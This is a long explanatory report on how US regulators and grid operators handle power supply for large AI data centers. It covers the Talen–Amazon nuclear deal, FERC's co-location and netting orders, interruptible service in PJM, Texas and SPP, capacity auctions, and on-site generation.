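On June 11, 2025, Talen and Amazon announced a 17-year agreement for up to 1,920 MW, worth about $18 billion to Talen. Under the new arrangement, Susquehanna sends its power to the grid and PPL delivers it to Amazon, so the supply is *in front of the meter*. Talen acts as Amazon's retail supplier under a Pennsylvania license. According to Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*, Amazon will pay all applicable transmission and distribution charges. Utility Dive reported that, according to Talen, this arrangement did not need FERC's approval because the plant no longer needed a special connection agreement.

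Deliveries should reach between 840 MW and 1,200 MW in 2029, and between 1,680 MW and 1,920 MW in 2032. Amazon gave up an option to stop at 480 MW. If Amazon takes less power than a minimum that rises each year, it must pay Talen the difference between the contract price and the market price, up to a cap.

Talen expects up to $1.4 billion a year at full volume. If Amazon took all 1,920 MW around the clock, that would be about $83 per megawatt-hour before delivery charges, or about three times Susquehanna's all-in cost of about $27 in 2025. Amazon was willing to pay that much even without the direct connection.

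The physical changeover is taking longer than Talen first said. In June 2025, the company planned to rewire the site during a refueling outage in spring 2026. In its annual report for 2025, it said the transition would begin only after the spring 2026 transmission work and should finish in spring 2027. In Talen Energy's *TLN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), on May 5, executives said the refueled reactor had returned to the grid the previous day and deliveries to Amazon were still rising, but they did not report that the changeover was complete. On the company's latest published schedule, some of the campus will still be behind the meter at the end of 2026.

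### How much the refusal changed

FERC's refusal directly blocked 180 MW, the difference between the existing limit and the one PJM requested. The replacement contract is for 1,920 MW, twice what Amazon originally planned. The switch to grid delivery probably explains part of the increase. No single reactor at Susquehanna can produce 1,920 MW, so a campus of that size with no grid supply would have to cut back at every refueling. Power delivered over the grid can come from Talen's other plants when a reactor is down, and Amazon can use it at any of its sites in Pennsylvania.

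The refusal may have delayed Amazon, but there is little evidence that it did. Amazon's third 120 MW step would have taken the campus to 360 MW, above the limit. Talen's executives said in May 2026 that construction there was continuing at a steady pace, with the developer filling data halls and connecting power. Talen has an interest in telling investors this, but it would struggle to hide a half-finished campus that its largest customer could not power.

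The clearest change is in who pays for the grid. Exelon and AEP's estimate implies that a 480 MW campus would owe about $140 million a year in charges it would otherwise have avoided. Nvidia's figures imply that a 1 GW campus costs $7.75 billion a year, or about $3.7 billion for 480 MW, so the charges add less than 4%. Amazon accepted them and doubled its order. Other customers benefit to the extent that the charges exceed the cost of serving the campus. PPL's president, Christine Martin, said that connecting large customers to the transmission system lowers that part of everyone's bill.

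The refusal did little for the region's power supply. Diverting 960 MW from Susquehanna to a campus behind the meter would have left PJM with 960 MW less generation for everyone else. Supplying the same campus from the grid adds 960 MW of demand, which leaves the same shortfall. Susquehanna's witnesses argued in 2024 that if a data center is going to be built anyway, it has the same effect on market prices in either place. The market monitor had warned that diverting power from nuclear plants would raise energy and capacity prices, but those prices can also rise when the data center connects normally.

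PJM has to hold reserves for ordinary demand, but it would need none for a campus that switched off whenever its reactor did. In that one respect, the refused arrangement would have burdened the grid less, provided that the breaker worked.

### The services FERC created in December 2025

In February 2025, FERC took up the questions it had left open by starting a separate case, in which it ordered PJM to defend its co-location rules. It combined the case with a complaint from Constellation that PJM had no such rules. PJM replied in March that its existing tariff was adequate, and described three arrangements its rules already allowed and five it could add. Two trade groups for power producers asked for 90 days of settlement talks, while the Data Center Coalition called co-location "a commercial arrangement—not a system problem".

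On December 18, 2025, FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because of how it treated co-located load. The order closed the gap that Susquehanna had tried to use with its clause. Whoever takes transmission service for a co-located campus must now choose between ordinary network service and two new services based on *contract demand*, the amount of grid power the customer signs up for. FERC also created an interim service for campuses waiting for network upgrades, according to Mondaq's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order on Data Center Co-Location in PJM Region*.

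Suppose a 500 MW campus sits beside a plant that supplies 400 MW of its power. Under network service, PJM plans the grid to carry all 500 MW, so the campus can rely on it if the plant fails. Under the firm contract-demand service, the campus could contract for just the remaining 100 MW. According to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*, the customer pays for the contracted amount for at least a year, whether or not it uses it, and owes a penalty if it draws more. If the plant fails, the campus must therefore cut its demand by 400 MW or supply that power from its own backup generators.

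A campus using the non-firm service can draw grid power only when the transmission system has room to spare and there is no emergency. PJM does not have to secure generation for the campus, so the customer pays no capacity charge, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loks*. Both contract-demand services require separate metering of the campus and the plant, and equipment that limits how much power the campus can take from the grid.

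| Service | What the campus can draw from the grid | What it pays for | Curtailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network service | All of its demand | Its demand at the zone's annual peak | Same priority as other firm customers |
| Firm contract demand | The contracted amount | The contracted amount, used or not | Same priority as other firm customers |
| Non-firm contract demand | Whatever the grid can spare | Transmission, but no generation capacity | Before firm customers |
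| Interim non-firm | Whatever the grid can spare until upgrades are finished | Set by the terms PJM files | Before firm customers |

The firm service could save a developer years of waiting. At the two-line substation that can supply only 300 MW of firm power, the campus with a 400 MW plant beside it needs 100 MW from the grid, so it could connect without a third line. Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* likewise says that a campus served mostly by on-site generation could buy less firm service and potentially avoid expensive upgrades and long delays.

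This is close to what Susquehanna wanted in 2024, a charge that reflects how much the campus uses the grid. But the campus has to choose a transmission service and cannot declare itself outside the system, and PJM measures how much power it draws. The cost of the new services depends on rates that FERC left to a *paper hearing*, a proceeding conducted through written filings. In that hearing, FERC also asked who should be eligible for the services and how PJM should cut off their users during emergencies, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*.

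FERC also made it more expensive to take an existing plant away from the grid. If a generator that now serves the whole region switches to a co-located campus, it must pay for any network upgrades PJM needs to keep the system reliable. Commissioner David Rosner said the order emphasized large customers building and paying for new generation. For new plants, FERC directed PJM to clarify several faster ways to connect, including a right to request less grid capacity than the plant's full output. For example, a new 600 MW plant that feeds a 500 MW campus might ask to send only 100 MW to the grid and so need a smaller connection.

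Turning the order into tariff language took months. On April 16, 2026, FERC accepted PJM's procedures for serving co-located campuses from new plants but rejected its revised definition of co-located load, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Further Compliance Filing in PJM Co-Location Proceedings* (2026). PJM had to file again by May 18.

### The 50 MW limit on netting

A developer could also avoid transmission charges through *netting*, in which a utility subtracts on-site generation from a customer's demand before PJM calculates what the utility owes. PJM's rules set no limit on how much demand a utility could subtract at one location, according to National Law Review. If a campus used 500 MW and a plant on its side of the meter produced 500 MW, the utility could report zero demand. PJM designed the rules for small installations such as rooftop solar, where an error hardly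 matters. PJM's planners would leave a 500 MW campus out of their models, although it would draw power from the grid if the plant failed. Data Center Frontier's *PJM Moves to Redefine Behind-the-Meter Power for AI Data Centers* describes such a campus as appearing invisible until then.

In the same December order, FERC found these rules unjust and unreasonable and told PJM to revise them and give existing users time to adjust (FERC, 2026). PJM proposed a threshold of 50 MW, which FERC later proposed as the minimum size for a large load. According to PJM's *Update Regarding BTMG Reforms and New Transmission Service Products* (2026), PJM would protect sites with existing agreements and give others three years to adjust. If FERC refused that protection, PJM would ask for a 200 MW threshold instead, which would have spared many existing industrial plants but also exempted sizable data centers.

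FERC accepted the 50 MW threshold in June 2026. According to the law firm Blank Rome (2026), FERC reasoned that the threshold addressed the risk of power shortages without being too restrictive, and that the cost to customers who lost netting had to be weighed against reliability and cost shifting. Backup generators do not count toward the threshold. FERC rejected PJM's request to measure the 50 MW by adding up the rated output of a site's generators.

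For the 500 MW campus, at least 450 MW would now count as demand on the transmission system. Its owner can pay less than an ordinary customer by taking one of the contract-demand services, but it must then accept a limit on how much power the campus draws and a penalty for exceeding it. Before the change, it could have avoided the charges and still drawn power from the grid in an outage.

PJM's November 2026 filing, which still needs FERC's approval, keeps the 50 MW limit on netting. Customers subject to curtailment would have five minutes to reduce their use after PJM orders it, and PJM could suspend service to those that fail. A 500 MW campus ordered to shed its whole load would need to drop 100 MW a minute, five times as fast as SPP normally lets its largest new customers change their demand. It could do this only if its own generators or batteries took over almost at once, or if its operators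 were ready to stop the chips' work.

Suspension is a stronger threat than the penalties in most tariffs. A campus next to a power plant could keep running on its output, but one using the interim service while it waited for a new line would lose its grid supply. The November 2023 outage at Susquehanna led only to a bill for the power used, but under rules like these, a campus that drew power for several hours when it was supposed to be off could lose its service.

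### Nuclear deals since the new rules

Amazon and Google still buy nuclear power through the grid, even though FERC has now opened a legal route to co-location. On September 30, 2026, Constellation and Amazon announced a 20-year agreement for 690 MW from the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which will continue to send all its output to the grid. In October, Constellation and Google announced a 20-year agreement to add 890 MW at existing reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They also announced a 15-year supply of another 2,700 MW from plants that will stay in PJM's market.

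Companies signed these deals before PJM had settled the terms of its new services, so the deals do not prove that companies have lost interest in co-location. The deals also supply power to sites across the region, which a direct connection cannot do. Talen said in June 2025 that it would keep pursuing legal ways to preserve behind-the-meter supply. A year later, its executives still reported strong interest in connecting to the grid and getting power from existing plants as soon as possible.

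Both Constellation deals add some new generation, unlike Amazon's contract at Susquehanna, where the companies have agreed only to study expansion. At Calvert Cliffs, 190 of the 690 MW (about 28%) will be new, arriving between 2030 and 2032. In Google's deal, about 25% will be new. The rest of the power in both deals will come from existing plants that already serve PJM's other customers. Joseph Bowring, who heads the firm that monitors PJM's market, has called for a stricter rule requiring new data centers to bring their own power from new plants.

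## Connection on conditions: being cut off first, or bringing new supply

A region needs enough power plants to meet its highest hour of demand, so some of them stand idle for most of the year. Suppose the plants can reliably produce 10,000 MW and existing customers use 9,700 MW on the hottest afternoon. A new 500 MW campus would raise the peak to 10,200 MW, 200 MW more than the plants can supply, although there would be enough power for everyone at almost every other hour. The utility can make the campus wait for a new plant, connect it now and risk blackouts on hot afternoons, or connect it on condition that it gives up as much as 200 MW when supply runs short. The last option is called *non-firm* or interruptible service. With *firm* service, the utility commits to supplying the customer at all times.

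Interruptible service can also make up for a missing line. The two-line substation can reliably supply the campus with only 300 MW, but it can carry the full 500 MW while both lines work. If one trips, the campus would have to drop to 300 MW within minutes, before the other line overheats.

A developer that insists on firm service can offer to bring new supply by building a power plant or battery or paying someone else to build one. The supply has to be new, because an existing plant already serves other customers.

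### How an interruption works

An interruptible contract defines what triggers a cut, which may be a failed line, a shortage declared by the grid operator, or a wholesale price above a fixed level. It also sets how much notice the customer gets. PJM proposed five minutes in November 2026, and one Texas program gives at least 24 hours.

When a data center loses grid power, batteries can run the computers until diesel generators start. The generators can then carry the site until the grid recovers, though their tanks often hold only a day or two of fuel. Backup generators are designed for limited emergencies, so they are less suitable for regular interruptions than batteries or a full-time power plant, according to Walsh, Farmer and colleagues (2026) in *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers*, a brief for state regulators from Duke University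 and the law firm Roselle.

The contract also needs a penalty, because a campus that ignores an order to cut its power use can leave the grid worse off than if it had never connected. Under PJM's proposal, a customer would lose the service for 120 days after its first failure to comply, and a second failure would end the service, according to Holland & Knight.

### Texas, the Great Plains and New England

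Texas law requires that large new customers can be cut off in a power shortage as a condition of connecting. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers customers of 75 MW or more. The utility of any such customer that connects after 2025 must have equipment to cut it off during *firm load shed*, the rotating blackouts that ERCOT orders when supply cannot meet demand. In an emergency, ERCOT can also direct large sites with their own backup generators to run them or reduce their electricity use, after reasonable notice. Critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities are exempt. The law requires ERCOT to create a voluntary program that pays large customers to cut their demand, with at least a day's notice.

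ERCOT has ordered rotating blackouts across its system only four times, in 1989, 2006, 2011 and 2021, so a data center could run for years without an order under the compulsory part of the law. But the 2021 blackouts lasted almost three days, longer than many sites could run on the fuel in their tanks, and icy roads would have made deliveries difficult. Voluntary cuts matter more to a developer's schedule, because ERCOT's batch study lets developers that accept them use more power than their allotment.

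SPP connects large sites sooner if they accept interruption. Its *Conditional High Impact Large Load Service* supplies a site on a non-firm basis for up to seven years, as a bridge to firm service. If a campus's chips last five years, the first set could wear out before the campus has firm power. If the new line or plant is late, the rules would let SPP keep interrupting the campus. But by then the campus will have employees and tenants and be paying local taxes, so officials will probably find it harder to restrict than a site that was never built.

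In November 2026, SPP proposed a second option, the *Price Adaptive Load Service*. It would last one to ten years and be available only where the customer needs no new network upgrades. SPP would cut off the customer's supply whenever the local wholesale price rose above $25 per megawatt-hour. Holland & Knight notes that MISO, NYISO and ISO New England proposed much higher price triggers.

Few AI developers are likely to want the $25 service. A 1 GW campus costs an estimated $7.75 billion a year before electricity, or about $885 for every megawatt-hour it could use. Leaving its buildings and equipment idle to avoid power at $26 or even $200 would waste far more than it saved. The service suits a cryptocurrency miner with old machines, whose main expense is electricity.

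ISO New England's proposal that firm customers bring new supply resembles the policy Ireland adopted in December 2025. The requirement may be hard to meet because New England's gas pipelines run close to full in cold weather and new plants face strong local opposition. A developer unwilling to build new supply there could take interruptible service or go to another region. New England has few very large data centers, so the rule would mostly affect projects that have not started.

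### PJM's missing 6,831 MW

PJM holds a capacity auction for each *delivery year*, which starts in June. A high price should attract new plants. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $333.44 for 2027/28, according to *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* in The Energy News Beat. Even so, the 2027/28 auction fell 6,623 MW short of what PJM needed to meet its reliability standard. The next auction, held June 30 to July 7, 2026, fell 6,831 MW short at the maximum price of $325, leaving a reserve margin of 14.4% against a 20% target.

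That shortfall leaves PJM with thinner reserves in 2028, so a heat wave or the loss of several plants is more likely to force it to cut customers off, though it does not mean PJM will run out of power. High prices had done little to bring in new supply. The July auction secured only 525 MW of new generation and upgrades to existing plants, according to Phillips's *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*. In PJM's simulation, removing the price cap raised the price to $554.72 and the auction's cost from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion. A higher cap might have encouraged some projects, but few developers could have finished a large plant between July 2026 and June 2028.

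The market monitor, Joseph Bowring, attributed 38% of the $16.4 billion to data centers in a preliminary estimate. He favors a separate auction for data centers.

On January 16, 2026, the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states agreed on principles urging PJM to offer new plants 15 years of guaranteed revenue through a special *backstop* auction, hold it by September, and charge data centers for the capacity it bought. mestes's *ANATOMY OF A DELAY* recounts that on June 30, PJM's more than 1,100 stakeholders voted on 13 proposals for the auction. Only one passed, and PJM's board judged that its voluntary terms were unlikely to secure enough capacity. The board ordered its own version on July 27, which left about two months for a federal review that normally takes 60 days.

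PJM filed its plan for the auction on July 31 and its plan for interrupting data centers on August 13. The interruption plan, called *Interim Resource Adequacy Service*, would have applied to new customers of 50 MW or more that started service after June 1, 2027. In a letter to state legislators, PJM (2026) summarized the principle that large loads would have to bring new generation to get firm, reliable service.

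Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* describes how the two options would have worked together. A 500 MW campus that brought 300 MW of new capacity could have relied on the grid for 300 MW, and the other 200 MW would have been open to interruption. To count, the new capacity generally had to take part in PJM's auctions for ten consecutive years and accept the auction price. PJM wanted to rule out deals that merely "repackaged" existing plants.

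Under PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), the grid operator would have responded to a shortage by first running all available plants and cutting non-firm exports and services. It would next have told utilities to reduce the uncovered demand of new data centers, and then called on factories and other customers that accept payment in advance for cutting their use. Voltage reductions and blackouts would have come last. A data center that reduced its use could have been paid up to half the rate PJM charges power plants that fail to deliver.

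PJM also wanted to exclude uncovered demand from its capacity auctions, starting with the auction for 2029/30. It would then no longer have bought capacity for data centers that had agreed to do without it, so their demand would not have raised the price for everyone else.

### Why FERC rejected the curtailment plan

PJM has no authority to switch off a retail customer. According to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*, PJM tried to work around this by assigning cuts to areas of the grid in proportion to their uncovered demand and leaving states and utilities to choose which customers to cut. Ascend Analytics' *PJM's Big Experiment is About to Begin* describes an earlier debate over whether data center flexibility in the region was a "regulatory fiction", partly because PJM could not enforce it.

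On October 9, 2026, FERC approved a registry of customers of 50 MW or more and rejected the rest of the plan. It found that the plan would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates and appear to discriminate against large loads", as quoted in T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. FERC objected that several provisions appeared to impose duties directly on data centers, most of which are retail customers, and that others appeared to determine which retail customers would lose power. It also said the payment for cutting demand looked like a retail rate, which only a state can set.

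A hypothetical pair of campuses illustrates the finding of possible discrimination. If both used 500 MW during the same emergency, but one had opened in May 2027 and the other in July, PJM would have interrupted only the newer one, although each added the same amount to the shortage. PJM answered that it had already planned for existing customers and had not bought capacity for the newer ones. That distinction is reasonable, and regulators often treat new customers differently when they cause new costs. But it did not help with the jurisdictional problem, which would have remained even if PJM had treated every campus the same.

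SPP's services avoid much of this difficulty because they add an optional transmission service, whereas PJM's plan made interruption the default for customers who did not bring supply. In its November filing, PJM returned to optional services of the kind FERC had already asked for.

Commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers. He wanted state regulators to set the order, and wanted cuts only after operators had used up voluntary reductions, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. PJM would have interrupted data centers before those voluntary reductions. Rosner's sequence makes more sense for customers already paid to be interrupted, but PJM's keeps those customers in reserve in case the shortage gets worse.

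The ruling left the decision to 13 states and the District of Columbia, which share the same power plants. If Ohio requires its data centers to be cut off first, the electricity they give up can supply homes in Virginia, while Ohio becomes a less attractive place to build. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for the others. A common rule from PJM would have solved that problem.

PJM needed emergency powers within days. From October 12 to 14, temperatures were up to 20 degrees above normal while many plants were closed for maintenance. A Department of Energy order, in effect from October 13 to 16, let PJM direct backup generators to run as a last resort before declaring the most serious level of emergency. The department estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation. The order gave PJM temporary authority over part of the equipment it had hoped to use under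 the rejected plan, and that authority came from the Energy Secretary, not FERC or the states.

### The backstop purchase and the question of who pays

PJM's backstop purchase would add the missing capacity instead of rationing power. PJM would run a one-time auction for up to 6,831 MW from new plants, batteries and customers that agree to reduce their use. It would pay each successful bidder the price it bid for up to 15 years, with the average capped at $555 per megawatt-day. Plants would have to open by the 2032/33 delivery year, so most would come too late for the shortage in 2028. Buying the full amount at the maximum average price would cost about $1.38 billion a year.

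FERC accepted most of this design on September 29, 2026, the day before bidding was due to open, but suspended it for five months. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* describes the objections. PJM planned to divide the cost among local areas according to near-term growth in demand, but its method could miss data centers already included in its basic forecast, so households might pay for plants built to serve those data centers. FERC also questioned the rules for transmission owners that leave PJM, and a requirement that utilities and other retail suppliers post $1.5 million of collateral for each megawatt, or $750 million for a supplier responsible for 500 MW.

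FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, called the result a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). A 2017 appeals court decision limits FERC's power to accept a proposal on condition that the applicant changes it, so FERC could not simply correct the filing. The grid writer mestes, who has a legal background, thinks FERC's changes were probably minor enough to make anyway, particularly as PJM had said it would not object to changes consistent with its aims. FERC instead told PJM how to fix the plan and invited a new filing.

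The Department of Energy supported FERC's objections in a statement on October 7, apparently its first such filing there in at least five years. It based its position on the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, introduced in March 2026 and expanded in July, in which companies voluntarily agree to protect consumers from price increases caused by large loads. The department reads the pledge to mean that large loads, "not American households or other business ratepayers", must fund the generation and infrastructure their projects need. Utilities that have signed include AEP, Dominion, Exelon, FirstEnergy and PPL (Howland, 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*).

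The pledge has political weight, but it does not determine what any customer pays. PJM also cited it in support of the interruption plan that FERC rejected two days after the department's statement. Even if every technology company intends to pay, FERC and the states still have to decide how to divide the costs.

PJM filed a revised backstop plan on October 29. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), the plan would divide the cost by comparing each area's actual summer 2026 peak with the large-load growth forecast for 2028/29. An area responsible for a fifth of the growth would pay a fifth of the cost. PJM lowered the collateral and removed an option for some cooperatives and municipal utilities to leave the program. Bidding would run from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and PJM would announce the results on May 10.

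By then the auction may have shrunk to a tenth of its original size. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large loads, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If they are right, much of the shortage came from projects that utilities no longer expect by 2028. The revised rules make an area's share of the bill depend on the growth its utility reports, which gives utilities a reason to leave out doubtful projects and perhaps some likely ones. If the new forecasts are too low, PJM will have too little capacity and still no right to interrupt the new data centers first.

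### The estimate of 76 GW

Interruptible service would matter much more if it could make room for most of the data centers waiting to connect. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the existing US grid could serve another 76 GW if the new customers could do without 0.25% of the electricity they would use at full power. For the 500 MW campus, that equals about 22 hours of full-power use a year.

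The study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas, which together account for about 95% of the country's peak. It treated each area's highest summer and winter demand as the limit of what the system could supply. It then added a constant new load, reducing it whenever the total would have exceeded that limit, and increased the load until the reductions reached 0.25% of the new load's maximum annual use.

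Most of the excess hours need only a partial reduction, so the cuts would spread over about 85 hours a year and last 1.7 hours each on average. If customers accepted cuts of 0.5%, the estimate rose to 98 GW, including about 18 GW in PJM. That 18 GW would still not cover the 30 GW of data center growth in PJM's forecast.

The estimate measures spare generation and leaves out the limits of individual power lines. A campus at the two-line substation could face a cut even when the region has plenty of power. The method also assumes that existing plants can meet any demand below the seasonal peak, although plants close for maintenance in spring and fall. The October emergency in PJM occurred in those conditions. Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning at PJM, told FERC that data center demand was like a rising sea level: "It is every hour of the day" (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM, FERC Focus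 on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference*, 2026). The study identifies a large resource, but 76 GW is closer to an upper limit than to the amount of data center demand that utilities could safely connect now.

Later researchers have examined what customers would have to promise. Walsh and colleagues suggest that a flexible customer should be able to give up at least half of its contracted power within five to ten minutes, for at least four hours at a time. It should also be available for interruption during at least 2% of the year, or 175 hours, about twice the average in the 2025 estimate. They want commitments to be voluntary and long-term, with earlier connection as the main reward.

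They also argue that regulators should not require a flexible customer to bring new generation, because a reliable cut in its power use relieves a shortage as well as a new plant would. This holds for the hottest afternoons in the 10,000 MW region. The argument weakens as more customers connect on those terms, because the hours of shortage grow and the region eventually needs the plant.

### Whether AI computing can be turned down

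Data center operators can reduce their demand on the grid without starting a generator. They can slow the chips, postpone less urgent work, or move work to another site. Some training runs can continue at lower power, but thousands of chips usually work in step, so slowing a few can delay the rest. A service that answers users' questions can't delay its answers for hours, but its owner may be able to send the questions to a data center elsewhere.

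In Phoenix in 2025, the software company Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours during a period of high demand, while keeping computing jobs within agreed performance limits. This is good evidence that software can choose which jobs to slow. But the cluster drew well under 1 MW, and a 500 MW campus would have to coordinate hundreds of times as much equipment. A 25% reduction is also only half the minimum that Walsh and colleagues recommend, so a campus would have to supply the rest from batteries or generators.

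Emerald AI has since taken part in a British demonstration with National Grid and the cloud company Nebius. It is also working with PJM, which plans or has begun studies at several data centers, including an Nvidia site in Manassas, Virginia. Until companies publish results from a large commercial site during a real shortage, grid operators have reason to rely more on generators and batteries than on software.

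The fault of July 22, 2026, was an unplanned, large-scale test of backup power. Data centers in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid and switched to their own generators. PJM now estimates that about 3,900 MW of load disconnected, equal to nearly eight 500 MW campuses. Data centers monitor the incoming voltage and may disconnect to protect their equipment when it dips, even if the grid recovers in a fraction of a second. A similar fault in the same area in July 2024 disconnected about 1,500 MW.

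The July incident shows that data centers drawing thousands of megawatts can leave the grid in moments and keep running, which is what an operator wants during a shortage. It also shows why an operator that relies on interruption has to control the timing. When so much demand disappears at once, plants suddenly produce more than customers use, and voltage can rise. The July disconnection caused worrying voltage fluctuations, though PJM and the transmission owners managed them. On November 16, PJM proposed rules that would require large computing sites to stay connected through such disturbances, according to The Vanguard USA.

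### What a few hours are worth

At $7.75 billion a year for 1 GW, the 500 MW campus costs about $440,000 an hour. Losing the equivalent of 22 hours of power a year would waste just under $10 million, or 0.25% of the campus's annual cost. Giving up half its power for 175 hours would waste about $39 million. Backup power would reduce either figure. Waiting a year for firm power with the chips already installed would waste about $3.9 billion, so a developer with the choice would nearly always be better off accepting the interruptions.

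A grid operator that offers interruptible service therefore gives up much of its leverage when the campus connects. It can delay the whole project before connection, but afterward it can only cut power for a limited number of hours and for reliability reasons, which may have little effect if the campus's generators start. Texas and SPP require equipment for disconnecting data centers remotely, but cutting grid power would not by itself stop a site with working backup.

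The penalty for disobeying an order to cut demand is a stronger threat to operators than the interruption itself. Under PJM's proposal, a 120-day suspension would idle about $1.3 billion of the campus's annual cost if the campus had no other full-time source of power. That should persuade most operators to cut demand for an afternoon when ordered. The utility cannot use the threat to demand anything else, because the contract allows the suspension only for a failure to reduce demand.

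Requiring developers to bring new supply affects them more than requiring them to be cut off first. A 500 MW plant would cost between $500 million and $1.5 billion, or 2% to 6% of the roughly $25 billion cost of the campus. The largest companies can afford that, but building a plant as quickly as a data center is harder. A developer that has to build one anyway may prefer to put it on its own land and depend less on the grid.

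## Generating power on site

A developer with its own power plant can start running chips before the utility finishes the substation or line needed for a grid connection. Most of these plants burn natural gas, which S&P Global expects to fuel more than 80% of the on-site generation announced in North America. The developer also takes over work that a utility normally does. In a comparison of power plants for a hypothetical 627 MW data center in West Texas, S&P Global noted that the data center's owner must pay for the plant and bear the risk that it breaks down.

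### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and batteries

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft connected to a generator. The largest turbines produce about 400 MW each. Utilities usually add a boiler and a steam turbine, which make more electricity from the exhaust heat. Such a *combined-cycle* plant gets 50% to 80% more electricity from the same amount of gas than a gas turbine alone, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). But building one takes about two years after the turbines arrive.

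AI developers have mostly chosen smaller machines. An *aeroderivative* turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator, and a crew can install one in two to four weeks. Industrial turbines of similar size cost slightly less but take longer to start. *Reciprocating engines* burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine does, though an 11 MW engine can be more than 45 feet long. They waste less fuel than turbines at part load.

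*Fuel cells* produce electricity without burning the gas. They strip hydrogen from it and combine the hydrogen with oxygen across a ceramic layer, which also produces water and carbon dioxide but little other air pollution. Bloom Energy makes nearly all the fuel cells that data centers have ordered. Fuel cells cost about twice as much as engines, and their working parts last five or six years. Batteries only store power, typically two to four hours' worth, but they can respond to changes in demand almost instantly.

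| Equipment | Size of one unit | Installed cost per MW | Wait for delivery | Cold start to full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1.7–2.0 million | 18–36 months | 5–10 minutes |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1.5–1.8 million | 12–36 months | About 20 minutes |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | $1.7–2.0 million | 15–24 months | About 10 minutes |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3–4 million | 18–24 months | Not published |

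Most of these figures date from December 2025, and turbines have since become much harder to get. By September 2026, turbine makers had no free delivery slots until after 2030, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026). Utilities want the same turbines but buy fewer engines. Engines and fuel cells still take 18 to 24 months from order to power, according to On Energy, a newsletter by an analyst at the energy research firm Enverus. Developers have therefore turned to engines. The engine capacity in development for data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW, as Martos (2026) found for the research group Global Energy Monitor.

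A developer that cannot wait can buy someone else's place in line. Holbrook and colleagues found a turbine slot that resold for 16% above its original price, or 46% counting all costs. In September, Anthropic agreed to take over 1.7 GW of generators that a Texas supplier had ordered from Caterpillar about two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. The price works out to $2 million per MW including installation, the top of the table's range for engines, so Anthropic seems to have avoided the wait without paying much extra.

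### Matching the grid's reliability

The average US customer has grid power 99.93% of the time, or all but about six hours a year. The grid achieves this with thousands of generators that can cover for one another. A plant that serves one campus needs its own spare generators. Engineers call a plant *N+1* if it can lose any one unit and still meet full demand, and *N+1+1* if it can do so while another unit is out for maintenance.

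Pandey and colleagues give the example of a site that needs 200 MW. With 11 MW engines, the owner would buy 26, or 286 MW. Normally, 23 of them run at about 80% of capacity. If one fails, the other 22 rise to about 83%, and three spares can cover for engines being serviced. With 30 MW turbines, the owner would buy nine. Seven run near full output, the eighth starts if one of them fails, and the ninth is free for an overhaul.

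At the same ratio, the 500 MW campus would need 65 engines with a total capacity of 715 MW. With 400 MW turbines, it would need two to meet demand, a third in case one failed and a fourth to allow for maintenance, or 1,600 MW in all. The large turbines burn less fuel per megawatt-hour, but the fuel savings would have to cover the cost of more than twice as much capacity. Small units therefore make sense for a single campus even apart from their shorter delivery times.

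OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has no grid connection. It will have 1.4 GW of computing equipment and more than 500 engines that can generate 2.3 GW. Cooling on the hottest days accounts for most of the difference, and spare units add 10% to 17%. Pandey and colleagues assume that an engine needs a minor service every 2,000 hours. If 500 engines each ran 8,000 hours a year, mechanics would do about 2,000 minor services a year, or nearly 40 a week.

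AI work makes it harder to power an isolated site because demand can jump by many megawatts in a fraction of a second. On the grid, the spinning mass of other generators absorbs much of such a jump. Short circuits can also be harder to detect on an isolated site, because a circuit breaker detects them by the surge of current they cause. Engines and turbines supply five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit, but batteries, solar panels and fuel cells supply at most about twice theirs, which may be too little to trip the breaker. A site without engines or turbines may need extra spinning machines to supply enough current.

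Fuel cells also need stored energy to cover sudden jumps in demand. Oracle plans a 2.45 GW fuel-cell plant for an OpenAI campus in New Mexico. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the plant would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, devices that release stored charge very quickly. The largest comparable installation has 58 MW.

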